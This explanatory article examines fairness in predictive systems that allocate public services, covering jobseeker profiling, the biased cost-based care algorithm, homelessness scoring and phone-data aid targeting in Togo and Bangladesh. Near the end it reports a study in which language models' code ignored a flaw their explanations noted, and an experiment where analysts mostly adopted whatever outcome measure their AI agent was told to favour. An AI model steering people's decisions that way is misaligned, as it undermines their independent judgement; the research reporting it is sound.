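# Fairness and equity in how predictive systems shape access to public services

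## How predictive systems decide who gets public support

Public bodies seldom have enough housing, training places or staff time for everyone who could use them, so they have to choose who gets them. Many now use a predictive allocation system, a procedure that scores people with a statistical model and uses the scores to decide who gets a public service or whose benefit claim an official checks. Employment offices score jobseekers on their chances of finding work. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes how homelessness services in North America rank people seeking housing by predicted vulnerability, and how schools there rank pupils by their risk of dropping out. These systems raise questions of fairness when they leave some groups, such as women, migrants or disabled people, with less of what they need than others in the same position.

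### One jobseeker in Sweden

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used staff interviews and internal documents to reconstruct how the Swedish public employment service handled new jobseekers in 2022. Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job that March. She registers online on her first day out of work, giving her age, gender, country of birth, education, any disability, and the occupation and hours she wants. She also books a remote meeting with a caseworker, which typically takes place within two weeks.

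The agency already holds records of earlier jobseekers and their outcomes, and it has chosen a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model predicts. Sweden used two main yes-or-no targets, a full-time job and a part-time job within six months. But when staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes of a job or full-time studies missing from the registry, so some people who had found work were counted as failures in the training data.

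A model here is a formula that turns a person's traits into a predicted probability. The agency adjusts the formula until its predictions fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Sweden's model used 26 inputs. Some came from the woman's own form and some from her earlier dealings with the agency. Others were the unemployment rate, median income, level of schooling and share of foreign citizens in her postcode. Because the agency had little data on individuals, the model's predictions depended heavily on these area figures, and it distinguished poorly between neighbours.

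The output is a score between 0 and 1, the sum of the two predicted probabilities, and a high score means good prospects. The Swedish agency recommends a programme to anyone who scores below a cutoff. If her score is 0.3 in March, when the cutoff for a newly unemployed person is 0.2, the agency recommends that she look for work on her own with digital tools. From September the agency applied a cutoff that started to rise after 180 days of unemployment. If she comes back in December and scores 0.3 again, she may well fall below the cutoff and be recommended for a programme, even though her predicted chances have not changed.

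The caseworker makes the decision and sees the recommended category but not the score. The caseworker asks the jobseeker eleven standard questions, can correct the inputs and run the model again, and has some freedom to depart from the recommendation. The jobseeker then searches for work independently, gets coaching from a private provider, or receives more intensive support such as vocational or language training. According to the agency, the model classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The agency updated the model in April 2023 because it performed poorly.

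Written out, the core of such a system is short. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, take an outcome y, such as months out of work, and the traits x that the agency can observe. A person counts as in need if y reaches a threshold t_β. The model estimates

f(x) = Pr[y ≥ t_β | x]

and the agency serves everyone with f(x) ≥ t_α. It sets t_α so that the share of people served does not exceed α, the programme's capacity. (Here a high score means high risk, the reverse of the Swedish scale.) The threshold t_β is a judgement about what need is; Germany, for instance, draws the line for long-term unemployment at one year. The threshold t_α is mostly a fact about money. If the agency hires more trainers, t_α falls, and people whose prospects have not moved get a place. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues stress that capacity, like the data and the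 quality of the service, is a choice, though most research on targeting treats it as given.

Agencies can also use the same scores in different ways. In Flanders, according to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), the employment service has used risk scores only to help staff decide whom to contact first, starting with the people at highest risk. The Austrian service's tool sorted jobseekers into three groups and aimed most support at the middle one, on the theory that expensive programmes do little for people with very good or very bad prospects. The Austrian model predicted lower chances of quick re-employment for women. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that women may therefore be more likely than men to get extensive support if the agency favours people with the worst prospects, but less likely if it favours those with middling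 prospects.

### Places, entitlements and checks

The complaint a person could reasonably make depends on what the system is for. When a service is scarce, the agency has a fixed number of places and more people who need them. El Salvador's education ministry could not afford to help every pupil at risk of dropping out, so Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, developed a model to identify the 10,000 at highest risk in the state of San Salvador. Social housing and vocational training often work this way too. Somebody in need will go without however good the model is, so the fairness question is whether people who were no worse off were helped ahead of those left out.

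At least on paper, cash aid and care hours are entitlements rather than rationed support. The law promises them to everyone who meets a set condition, so the agency has to estimate each person's eligibility or level of need. A wrong estimate deprives a person of support they were owed, regardless of how anyone else fared. Where officials cannot check incomes, they may use a proxy means test, a model that estimates a household's poverty from easily observed traits. But a cash programme that can pay only a fifth of poor households is rationing aid, even if the statute calls it an entitlement.

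Courts and watchdogs have already examined automated decisions about public support. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), South Africa introduced automated vetting for its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020, the High Court later found the vetting unconstitutional, and the government has appealed. In Australia, aged-care assessors cannot override a digital assessment tool's result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the government had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

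A system can also pick claims for investigation, which burdens the people selected with demands for documents, delays, and perhaps a suspended payment. People who did nothing wrong have a grievance when they come under suspicion, especially if this happens to one group more than another. Galdón-Clavell notes in *Applied and Filtered* (2026) that a Dutch court ruled one such system, SyRI, unlawful in 2020 on human rights grounds.

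### Four outcomes of a yes-or-no prediction

Each person is either selected or not, and in time either has the outcome or doesn't, so there are four possible results. The example below uses 1,000 jobseekers and a training programme with room for 100. Its base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 15%. This is realistic, since about 15% of the German unemployment spells in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) lasted more than a year. The split in the table's first row is invented, and the columns show what would happen to people without the training.

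| | Out of work for over a year | Finds work sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered training | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Not offered training | 105 | 795 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The 105 people in need whom the system passed over are exclusion errors, and the 55 who got a place without needing it are inclusion errors. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of people in need whom the system selects, here 45 of 150, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people not in need whom it selects, here 55 of 850, or about 6.5%. Precision is the share of selected people who are in need, here 45 of 100. Although the false positive rate is low, those 55 people fill more than half of the training places. When few people have the outcome, a system can look very accurate on one measure and rather bad on another.

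Capacity also limits recall. With 100 places and 150 people in need, a perfect model would reach only 67% of them. Rodolfa and colleagues note that because the number of places is fixed, precision determines recall, so each extra correct choice among the 100 raises both. Choosing people at random would give an average precision of 15%, the base rate. In three of the four settings that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, their models were roughly twice as precise as random selection. In the fourth, a mental health outreach programme in Kansas for people at risk of another jail booking, the base rate was 12% and the model's precision was more than four times that.

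Calibration describes the scores before anyone applies a cutoff. Scores are calibrated if, in every group, the people with a given score experience the outcome at the rate the score predicts. Among women with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should end up out of work for a year, and the same should hold for men. Researchers have built formal fairness criteria from these quantities, and some of the criteria conflict.

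Whether it is worse to select someone wrongly or to pass them over wrongly depends on what selection brings. When it brings help, such as training, people wrongly passed over go without support they needed. Selecting people who don't need the help does them little harm, although it costs money and, in a full programme, takes places from others. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore compare groups by recall when a programme offers help. A gap in recall means that the programme reaches a larger share of the people in need in one group than in another. For punitive decisions, such as refusing bail, they regard false positives as the likelier concern, because the harm falls on people wrongly flagged. Benefit checks are more like bail decisions than offers of training.

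This is a good default, but it fits employment services less well because their help often comes with conditions. US states have to predict which claimants will use up their unemployment benefits, and those identified must attend re-employment workshops. A Swedish jobseeker who refuses a programme can face a sanction. These conditions make error rates harder to interpret. Kern and colleagues report an evaluation by the researchers Desiere and Struyven, who found that the Flemish model wrongly labelled migrants, disabled people and older jobseekers as high risk more often than others. The error helps these groups if the label brings an early call from a useful counsellor, but harms them if it brings closer supervision or lower expectations. Error rates don't show which of these happens, so someone also has to find out how people are treated after they are labelled.

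### What prediction replaced

Before statistical models, agencies mostly relied on caseworkers' judgement or on fixed rules, such as a minimum time out of work before support begins. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) argues that agencies in the United States relied mainly on rules, using waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding as its cases. Under such rules, which include points schemes, officials manually choose which attributes should earn priority, divide continuous measures into categories (such as income below a threshold), and set how much priority each category gets.

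Moving from points schemes to predictive systems took only a small change. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, adopted in the 1990s, adds up 18 weighted factors, much as a points scheme would, but its weights come from a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. In the same decade, the US required state unemployment programmes to use statistical profiling.

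Agencies had several reasons to adopt predictive systems. Intensive support is expensive, and part of it goes to people who would have found work anyway. Caseloads are also heavy. The OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* reports an average of 665 clients per counsellor in Greece in May 2024. A model treats identical cases the same way, while two caseworkers may not. Kern and colleagues cite more than sixty years of psychological research in which simple statistical rules outperformed people at predicting things like academic success and job performance.

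By 2023, 78% of the employment services in an OECD survey used a profiling tool, and roughly one in six used one built on AI. Ireland sorts jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of leaving unemployment within a year. The Netherlands uses about 20 questionnaire items, while Estonia's model uses about 60 variables and also predicts who will become unemployed again. Flanders uses four colour bands, plus a black category for people with too little data to score, which gets the same top priority as the worst band. In Norway a counsellor must confirm the computer's suggestion, and Finland plans an AI service for assessing support needs in 2027, according to the 2025 capacity report of the PES Network, which links Europe's public employment services. Nineteen of the 32 services in that report use AI, though this includes uses such as career chatbots.

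Concerns about fairness developed alongside these tools, first in criminal justice. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) extended these concerns to public services, including housing assistance. In 2020 critics raised a similar objection to Austria's jobseeker tool, arguing that it was more likely to place people from groups that already faced discrimination in the low-prospects category, where they could receive less support. The tool's defenders dispute this.

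Johnson and Zhang (2019), in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, responded to accounts like Eubanks's by asking how agencies allocate these resources without an algorithm. The question matters because priority lists made by hand can also disadvantage people. In a direct comparison for Flanders, a prototype model correctly classified 66% of jobseekers, compared with 58% for a simple set of rules, but the model had a wider gap in false positive rates between disadvantaged groups and everyone else.

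## What the system predicts in place of need

Nobody keeps a record of need itself, which is a difficulty for both points schemes and statistical models. An agency's files show what people cost, which services they used, how long they drew benefits and what they told an interviewer. Developers pick one of these as the target variable, and the model learns to predict it as a substitute for need. If the substitute systematically misstates need, for instance by understating one group's need more than another's, researchers call this label bias ("label" is the machine-learning word for the recorded outcome). The usual accuracy tests can't detect it, because they compare the predictions with the same faulty record.

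### How an accurate model ranks a group too low

Suppose a health service treats two groups of 100 patients who are equally ill. In each group, 20 patients have one chronic condition, 20 have two, and so on up to five. People in group B live further from clinics and find it harder to get time off work, so they see doctors less often. The service spends $2,000 a year per condition on patients in group A and $1,500 on patients in group B, and these amounts stay the same every year.

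| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly spending per patient, group A | Yearly spending per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 20 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 20 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 20 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | 20 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

The service has 40 places in a nursing programme for its sickest patients. It trains a model to predict next year's spending from this year's bills. Because spending is stable, the model is always right, so it is calibrated for spending in both groups. But among patients with a predicted cost of $6,000, who all go on to cost that much, those in group A have three conditions and those in group B have four.

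The 40 highest scores all belong to the group A patients with four or five conditions. Group B's sickest patients, at $7,500, just miss the cutoff. If need means having five conditions, recall is 100% in group A and zero in group B, even though all the model's predictions are correct.

The algebra is short. Let H be a patient's number of conditions and k the yearly spending per condition in that patient's group. Next year's spending is kH, and a perfect model gives each patient a score R equal to it, so

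H = R / k

At any score, group B patients therefore have about 1.33 times as many conditions as group A patients (2,000/1,500). More spending data won't reduce that ratio, since the predictions are already perfect. Removing group membership from the inputs won't either, because past bills already reflect the difference between the groups.

### The US care-management study

Real groups overlap far more than these two, but American hospitals were using a programme with the same flaw. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Science* in October 2019, documented the flaw and became the founding study on target choice. The study examined Impact Pro, a commercial algorithm that UnitedHealth Group sells through its subsidiary Optum, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Hospitals use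 it to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year, and government agencies use similar ones.

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, excluding race, to predict total medical costs. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. Unusually for a commercial product, outsiders could link each score to later costs and medical records.

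Obermeyer and colleagues' test for bias compares the average outcome Y of Black and white patients who have the same score R. There is no bias if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same healthcare costs the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at equal scores.

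The two results are consistent because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer specialist visits and operations, though more emergency visits and dialysis. The study lists possible causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and distrust of the health system, but could not determine how much each contributed. It also cites a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

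The study estimated in two ways how much this affected who got in. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used hindsight about who was ill, which no agency has when it selects people. To compare models that a hospital could build, the researchers also trained three that differed only in their target. The table shows what the top 3% of patients under each model accounted for.

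| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, but none does badly on the others. A buyer comparing accuracy figures would have had little reason to worry about the choice of target, yet that choice nearly doubled the Black share of the top group.

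Doctors' discretion made only a small difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The vendor repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same data and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to build the change into a future version.

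### Objections and later findings

New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth the day the study appeared in print, telling the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The model did predict cost well, which is why the flaw had been hard to see. A conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured outcome, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*.

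The company also said that the score was one input among many and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most. An industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, objected that the study covered a single medical centre, and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported both responses. The company's own replication largely resolves the single-centre objection as it applies to the scores. It is less clear how hospitals used them, since doctors at this hospital corrected little of the gap but doctors elsewhere may have done better.

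Later researchers have mostly returned to the same case. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) asked whether a developer who has to predict cost should use all the available inputs. They trained two cost-prediction models on a synthetic version of the hospital data, released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic traits. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients, at every capacity they tested.

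In the example with two groups, a model given only the number of conditions can't distinguish the groups. It predicts $8,750 for every patient with five conditions, the average of the two groups' spending, and the 40 places go to the 40 sickest people. This model is less accurate at predicting spending but better at identifying need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a more general result for models that are linear in the extra input. Dropping that input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people alike on the other inputs, it correlates with the substitute and either correlates with the true outcome in the opposite direction or doesn't correlate with it at all. Developers usually can't compute the correlation with the true outcome, so they have to justify their assumptions about it from what they know of the setting.

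In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a statistical test of whether another algorithm could be both fairer and more accurate than the existing one. They found that the hospital could have used a much fairer algorithm without losing any accuracy.

In a recent re-audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the cost score in the synthetic data into a prediction of chronic illness and grouped patients with similar medical prospects. They detected no error overall, but the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third of the records and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, so part of their disadvantage arose because the score understated illness in very sick patients, both Black and white. Correcting the score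 for the very sick would remove that part, but not the gap that remained between Black and white patients within the third. These re-analyses all concern one hospital, though, and the vendor's replication is the only check on separate patients.

### Service use and months out of work

Past use of services is a misleading measure of need wherever access is unequal. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries all predicted strokes. These have little to do with strokes but identify people who use a lot of health care, so a model that relies on them may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

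The distortion can also work in the opposite direction. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) recounts that critics have asked whether child protection screening algorithms simply flag families who deal with social services more. A family that relies on public help leaves more records than one that can pay a private therapist, and being flagged may lead to an investigation. Coston also cites the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to find fraudulent claims but took as its target any inaccurate claim, including those with honest mistakes.

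Employment services mostly predict how long someone will be out of work, which depends partly on whether employers discriminate. If employers reject applicants with foreign names, those applicants stay unemployed for longer, and the model predicts longer unemployment for others like them. Unlike the hospital's patients, the group then looks worse off than its skills would suggest. For an agency that gives most help to people with the worst prospects, this may not be an error, since these jobseekers do face a longer search. It becomes an error when a caseworker reads the score as a measure of ability, or when the agency, like Austria's, aims its support at people with middling prospects. A jobseeker can then lose a training place because employers discriminate.

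Records of unemployment have a further defect, which is that they reflect the help people have already had. Suppose an agency used to give single parents intensive coaching, and most of them found work within six months. A model trained on those records will rate single parents as easy to place, and the agency may withdraw the coaching that made them so. What the agency wants to know is how long a person would be out of work without help, written Y(0). If T = 1 marks people who got help and T = 0 those who did not, the agency can estimate it from past records as

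E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

which means training the model only on people who went without. This works if some people with every combination of recorded traits X went without help, and if they did not otherwise differ from those who got it. Caseworkers who picked out the most motivated clients for coaching would break the second condition. (Whether to choose people by this risk, or by how much the service would change it, is a separate question.)

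### Questionnaires for homeless people

Homelessness services in the United States have often assessed people by asking them directly, most commonly with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). Staff interview a homeless person about matters such as illness, drug use and emergency hospital visits, and add up points based on the answers. The tool is a points scheme rather than a trained model, but the answers stand in for need, as costs did in the hospital case.

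Federal rules helped the VI-SPDAT spread. Since 2012 the Department of Housing and Urban Development has required the communities it funds to standardise their assessments and put the most vulnerable people first, according to the University of Southern California's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023*. Dozens of communities had adopted the VI-SPDAT by 2015. In 2015 the department described the evidence for such tools as limited, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023).

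*Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) compared scores in four areas, including Multnomah County in Oregon. People of colour scored lower on average than white people, and white people got priority for permanent supportive housing, which combines a home with continuing care. The Markup, a news organisation, then analysed more than 130,000 interviews from Los Angeles and found lower scores for Black and Latino people too.

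A gap in average scores is weaker evidence than Obermeyer and colleagues had, because groups can differ in need. Showing that equally vulnerable people score differently takes a separate measure of vulnerability, such as the blood tests used in the hospital study. There are still reasons to suspect the questions. Hennepin County's *Dismantling racism* says the four-area study found that the tool leaned towards vulnerabilities that white people are more likely to report. Caseworkers quoted in Housing Studies Association's *Racial equity demands bespoke homeless assessments* pointed to mistrust of institutions and to interviewers who don't look like the person they are questioning. A person who plays down an addiction to a stranger gets a lower score as a result. Other caseworkers in the same research said the racial criticism did not apply to their own area.

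Lower scores also don't necessarily lead to fewer homes. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) acknowledges a 2018 report that found Black people slightly over-represented in the Los Angeles agency's permanent housing programme. Scores alone are therefore a poor guide to who was housed. The finding doesn't show that the tool is fair, however, because a group's share of places is weak evidence of whether people in equal need had equal chances.

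Replacing the VI-SPDAT has been slow. National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (2022) warned that no substitute was ready for use everywhere, and Los Angeles went on using the tool after deciding to drop it. Places that did switch went in different directions:

- Hennepin County in Minnesota suspended the tool in March 2020 and turned to three plainer criteria: disability, chronic homelessness and months spent homeless.
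- The Oregon homelessness network outside the large cities developed its own assessment in 2022, which Portland State University's *Coordinated Entry Tool Assessment* set out to evaluate.
- Fresno and Madera counties in California commissioned a local questionnaire. Central Valley Health Policy Institute's *Racial Equity Analysis* discusses whether its wording should capture vulnerability or acuity, roughly a person's exposure to harm or the severity of their present problems.
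- Allegheny County in Pennsylvania replaced the interview score with an algorithm that assesses each client's risk.

Hennepin's criteria are easier to check than answers about addiction, but they are also proxies for need. A person who spends the winter on relatives' sofas may have fewer months of homelessness without being much safer.

### What a better target requires

In the hospital, changing the target removed most of the measured bias without a new statistical method, but it required data that many agencies lack. The researchers could count chronic conditions because they had medical records linked to the insurance claims. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes things that are fundamentally unobservable, such as whether a person really committed a crime, from things that could be measured if practical barriers were removed, such as detailed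 health needs. An agency can pay for assessments to measure the second kind, but for the first it can only compare imperfect records.

Even a good target inherits some of the old problem. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave illness undiagnosed. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that diagnoses also depend on clinicians' judgement. Return to the two groups, and suppose that doctors have missed one condition in each of group B's sickest patients. Ranked by recorded conditions, these 20 patients now tie with the 40 patients across both groups who really have four, and a lottery would give them about a third of the last 20 places. Their recall is about 33%, better than zero under the spending target but still far short of group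 A's 100%. By the same logic, Obermeyer and colleagues may have understated the gap in illness, since part of their evidence came from diagnoses. (People who don't appear in the records at all are a harder case.)

Agencies that can't afford full data can check a target on a sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group and using it to decide which inputs to keep. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify cost as the biased target and help choose a better one using 1,024 patient records, 3% of the available data.

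Coston proposes a test to run before deployment. The analyst lists outcomes that the model may legitimately predict and one that it must not, such as race. The model passes only if its average error is reliably larger on the forbidden outcome than on every permitted one. In an admissions example, a model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive, and passing rules out only the forbidden outcome the analyst named. The test would have caught the hospital's problem only if someone already suspected it, because they would have had to name high spending as the forbidden outcome and have illness data to compare it with.

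Testing can't establish what a programme is for. If its purpose is to save money, cost is a reasonable target, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this was part of the aim. But they argue that care management doesn't lower costs overall and works mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable costs would have been a better target even for a hospital concerned only with its budget. This is a strong argument against predicting total cost, but it doesn't settle whether to predict avoidable costs or illness. Black patients make up 21.0% of the top group when the system predicts avoidable costs and 26.7% when it predicts illness. The vendor had chosen the target for every hospital that bought the product, and for patients who didn't know there was a choice.

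Governments make similar choices when they build their own systems. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes research by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi on SISFOH, the system Peru uses to classify households as poor. They argue that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and whom it considers deserving, and that the systems should stay open to democratic challenge.

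Analysts have also begun to leave the choice of target to language models. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write prediction programs for settings where past help had affected the recorded outcomes, as in the coaching example. Without guidance, the newest five handled this correctly in 78% of employment tasks, 23% of child-welfare tasks and 2% of health tasks. In some of the faulty answers, the explanation included the problem but the code did not account for it. A plain description of the service and the purpose of the predictions brought the newest models close to 100%. But analysts may not notice when that description is missing. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

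## Who is missing or misrecorded in the data

Even with a well-chosen target, an agency can only score people it has data on, and a model can only learn from recorded outcomes. Gaps in these records rarely affect every group equally.

### Four kinds of gap

Some people have no record at all. Someone without a phone can't appear in phone data, and no change to the model will give them a score. Let c be the share of a group's members in need who appear in the data, and r the model's recall among them. The programme's recall for the whole group is then

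recall = c × r

Two groups can have the same r and still fare very differently because c differs.

Other records cover only people who have used public services. A county may hold years of entries on a tenant who has stayed in shelters and almost nothing on a neighbour who has fallen behind on the rent for the first time. The neighbour is likely to get a low risk score because the model has so little data about them.

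Agencies also tend to learn outcomes only for the people they selected earlier. Suppose 5% of benefit claims are wrong in each of two districts with 10,000 claims each. Inspectors find 50 wrong claims among the 1,000 they check in the first district and 5 among the 100 they check in the second. If the training data treat unchecked claims as correct, the first district appears to have ten times the error rate, and an agency that uses a model trained on those data to assign inspectors will send even more of them there. Training on the checked claims alone gives the correct rate of 5% for both, provided the inspectors picked claims at random within each district. If they picked claims that looked suspicious, the checked claims are unrepresentative.

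Entries can be wrong or out of date. A bank record may show a loan as pay, and last year's file may list a job that someone has since lost. People with irregular earnings are especially exposed to these errors.

### Phone records and emergency cash in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained nothing on wealth. It did have a recent voter roll that listed occupations, so it began by paying about 510,000 people, mostly informal workers in and around the capital.

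The government then wanted to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, evaluate the method they developed for this. The government first used wealth estimates from satellite images to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. The researchers then surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone and estimated each one's poverty with a proxy means test. They trained a model to predict that estimate from hundreds of measures of phone use, such as calls at night, mobile data and call locations. The programme could afford to pay only 29% of those who registered, so it sent mobile money to the people with the lowest predicted wealth.

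In simulations, the phone model missed 53% of the poorest 29% of subscribers, while the alternatives open to the government missed between 59% and 78%. The worst alternative was the original preference for informal workers, which did worse than a lottery would have in these rural areas. But the survey had not measured consumption, so the researchers judged every method against their proxy means test, which explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The test probably misclassified some people as poor and others as not poor.

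When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over choosing whole areas. Phone numbers also change hands or lapse. About a fifth of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so their owners would have had no score.

The researchers checked the method for fairness using a national household survey from 2018–2019. They compared people's predicted wealth ranks with their actual ranks, and each group's share of places with its share of the poorest 29%. Women were not systematically more likely than men to be wrongly left out. Differences by ethnicity, religion, age and household type were small. The largest imbalances came from methods that chose whole areas.

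This is reassuring about the model, but the audit covered only the 4,171 households, out of 6,171, whose phone numbers matched the operators' records. Households that gave no number were poorer, consuming $1.75 per person a day against $2.56 for those that gave one. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. If the model's recall is 47% for both sexes among phone owners, and poor people own phones at the same rates as their neighbours, the formula above gives a recall of about 16% for poor rural women and 33% for poor rural men. The real gap may have been smaller, since several people could register on one phone if each had a SIM card, and phone ownership was rising, but an audit limited to phone users could not have detected it.

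The model was also only the last of several hurdles. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people got past each one:

| Requirement | Estimated share who met it |
|---|---|
| Being registered to vote | 83–98% |
| Having a phone, personally or in the household | 50–85% |
| Having used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 72–97% |
| Trying to register | 35–46% |
| Completing the registration | 72% |
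| Being selected by the model, if among the poorest 29% | 47% |

The same people often fail at several of these steps, so multiplying the shares would overstate the total loss. But non-application alone kept out more than half of the eligible population. Registration took four attempts on average and required basic reading and digital skills. A better model would not have helped people who gave up during registration.

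### Surveys, neighbours and satellite maps

A later experiment compared phone data with two methods that aid programmes use more often, proxy means tests and selection by residents. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme in southern Bangladesh that gave about $300 each to 22,000 households and aimed to reach the poorest 21%. The researchers measured consumption in 5,006 households and built a proxy means test from 45 traits, such as household size and roofing material. They also obtained phone records from all four mobile operators, with people's consent. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, 12 to 25 residents met to identify the poorest households.

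The table shows each method's recall, which is the share of the poorest 29% in Togo and the poorest 21% in Bangladesh that it correctly identified.

| Method | Rural Togo | Togo nationwide (simulated) | Southern Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| Poorest small areas | 33% | 48% | 24% |
| Community ranking | – | – | 26% |
| Phone records | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Proxy means test | – | 63% | 52% |

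The proxy means test did best by a wide margin, though both studies tested it under favourable conditions. It also requires surveying every household, so using phone data can still do more good where a small budget has to cover many people.

Missing phones were a much smaller problem in Bangladesh. Only 4% of the surveyed households had no phone, and they were no poorer on average than the rest. In the simulations they were still placed last in line, along with other households that couldn't be scored, but this did not systematically hurt the poor. Whether phone data leave out the neediest therefore has to be checked in each country.

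Neighbours may know about people whom the records miss. In Aiken and colleagues' comparison, community ranking selected widows and widowers more often than the phone model or the proxy means test did. Neighbours may have known of hardships that a consumption survey doesn't capture, or they may have thought widowhood deserved priority in itself. In either case, judging community ranking by consumption alone slightly understates its value. But it was no better than phone data at identifying households that considered themselves poor. The researchers found no evidence that neighbours systematically excluded ethnic minorities or socially isolated households, which had been a concern about community ranking meetings.

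Satellite images can be used to estimate wealth in places that no surveyor has visited. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* explains how researchers train a model on images paired with wealth measured in surveys, then apply it where there are no surveys. Togo's map relied on surveys from neighbouring countries. Choosing the poorest cantons on this map reached 48% of the poorest people nationwide, well above the 29% from random choice. Within the 100 poorest cantons, the same method reached 33%, barely better than chance.

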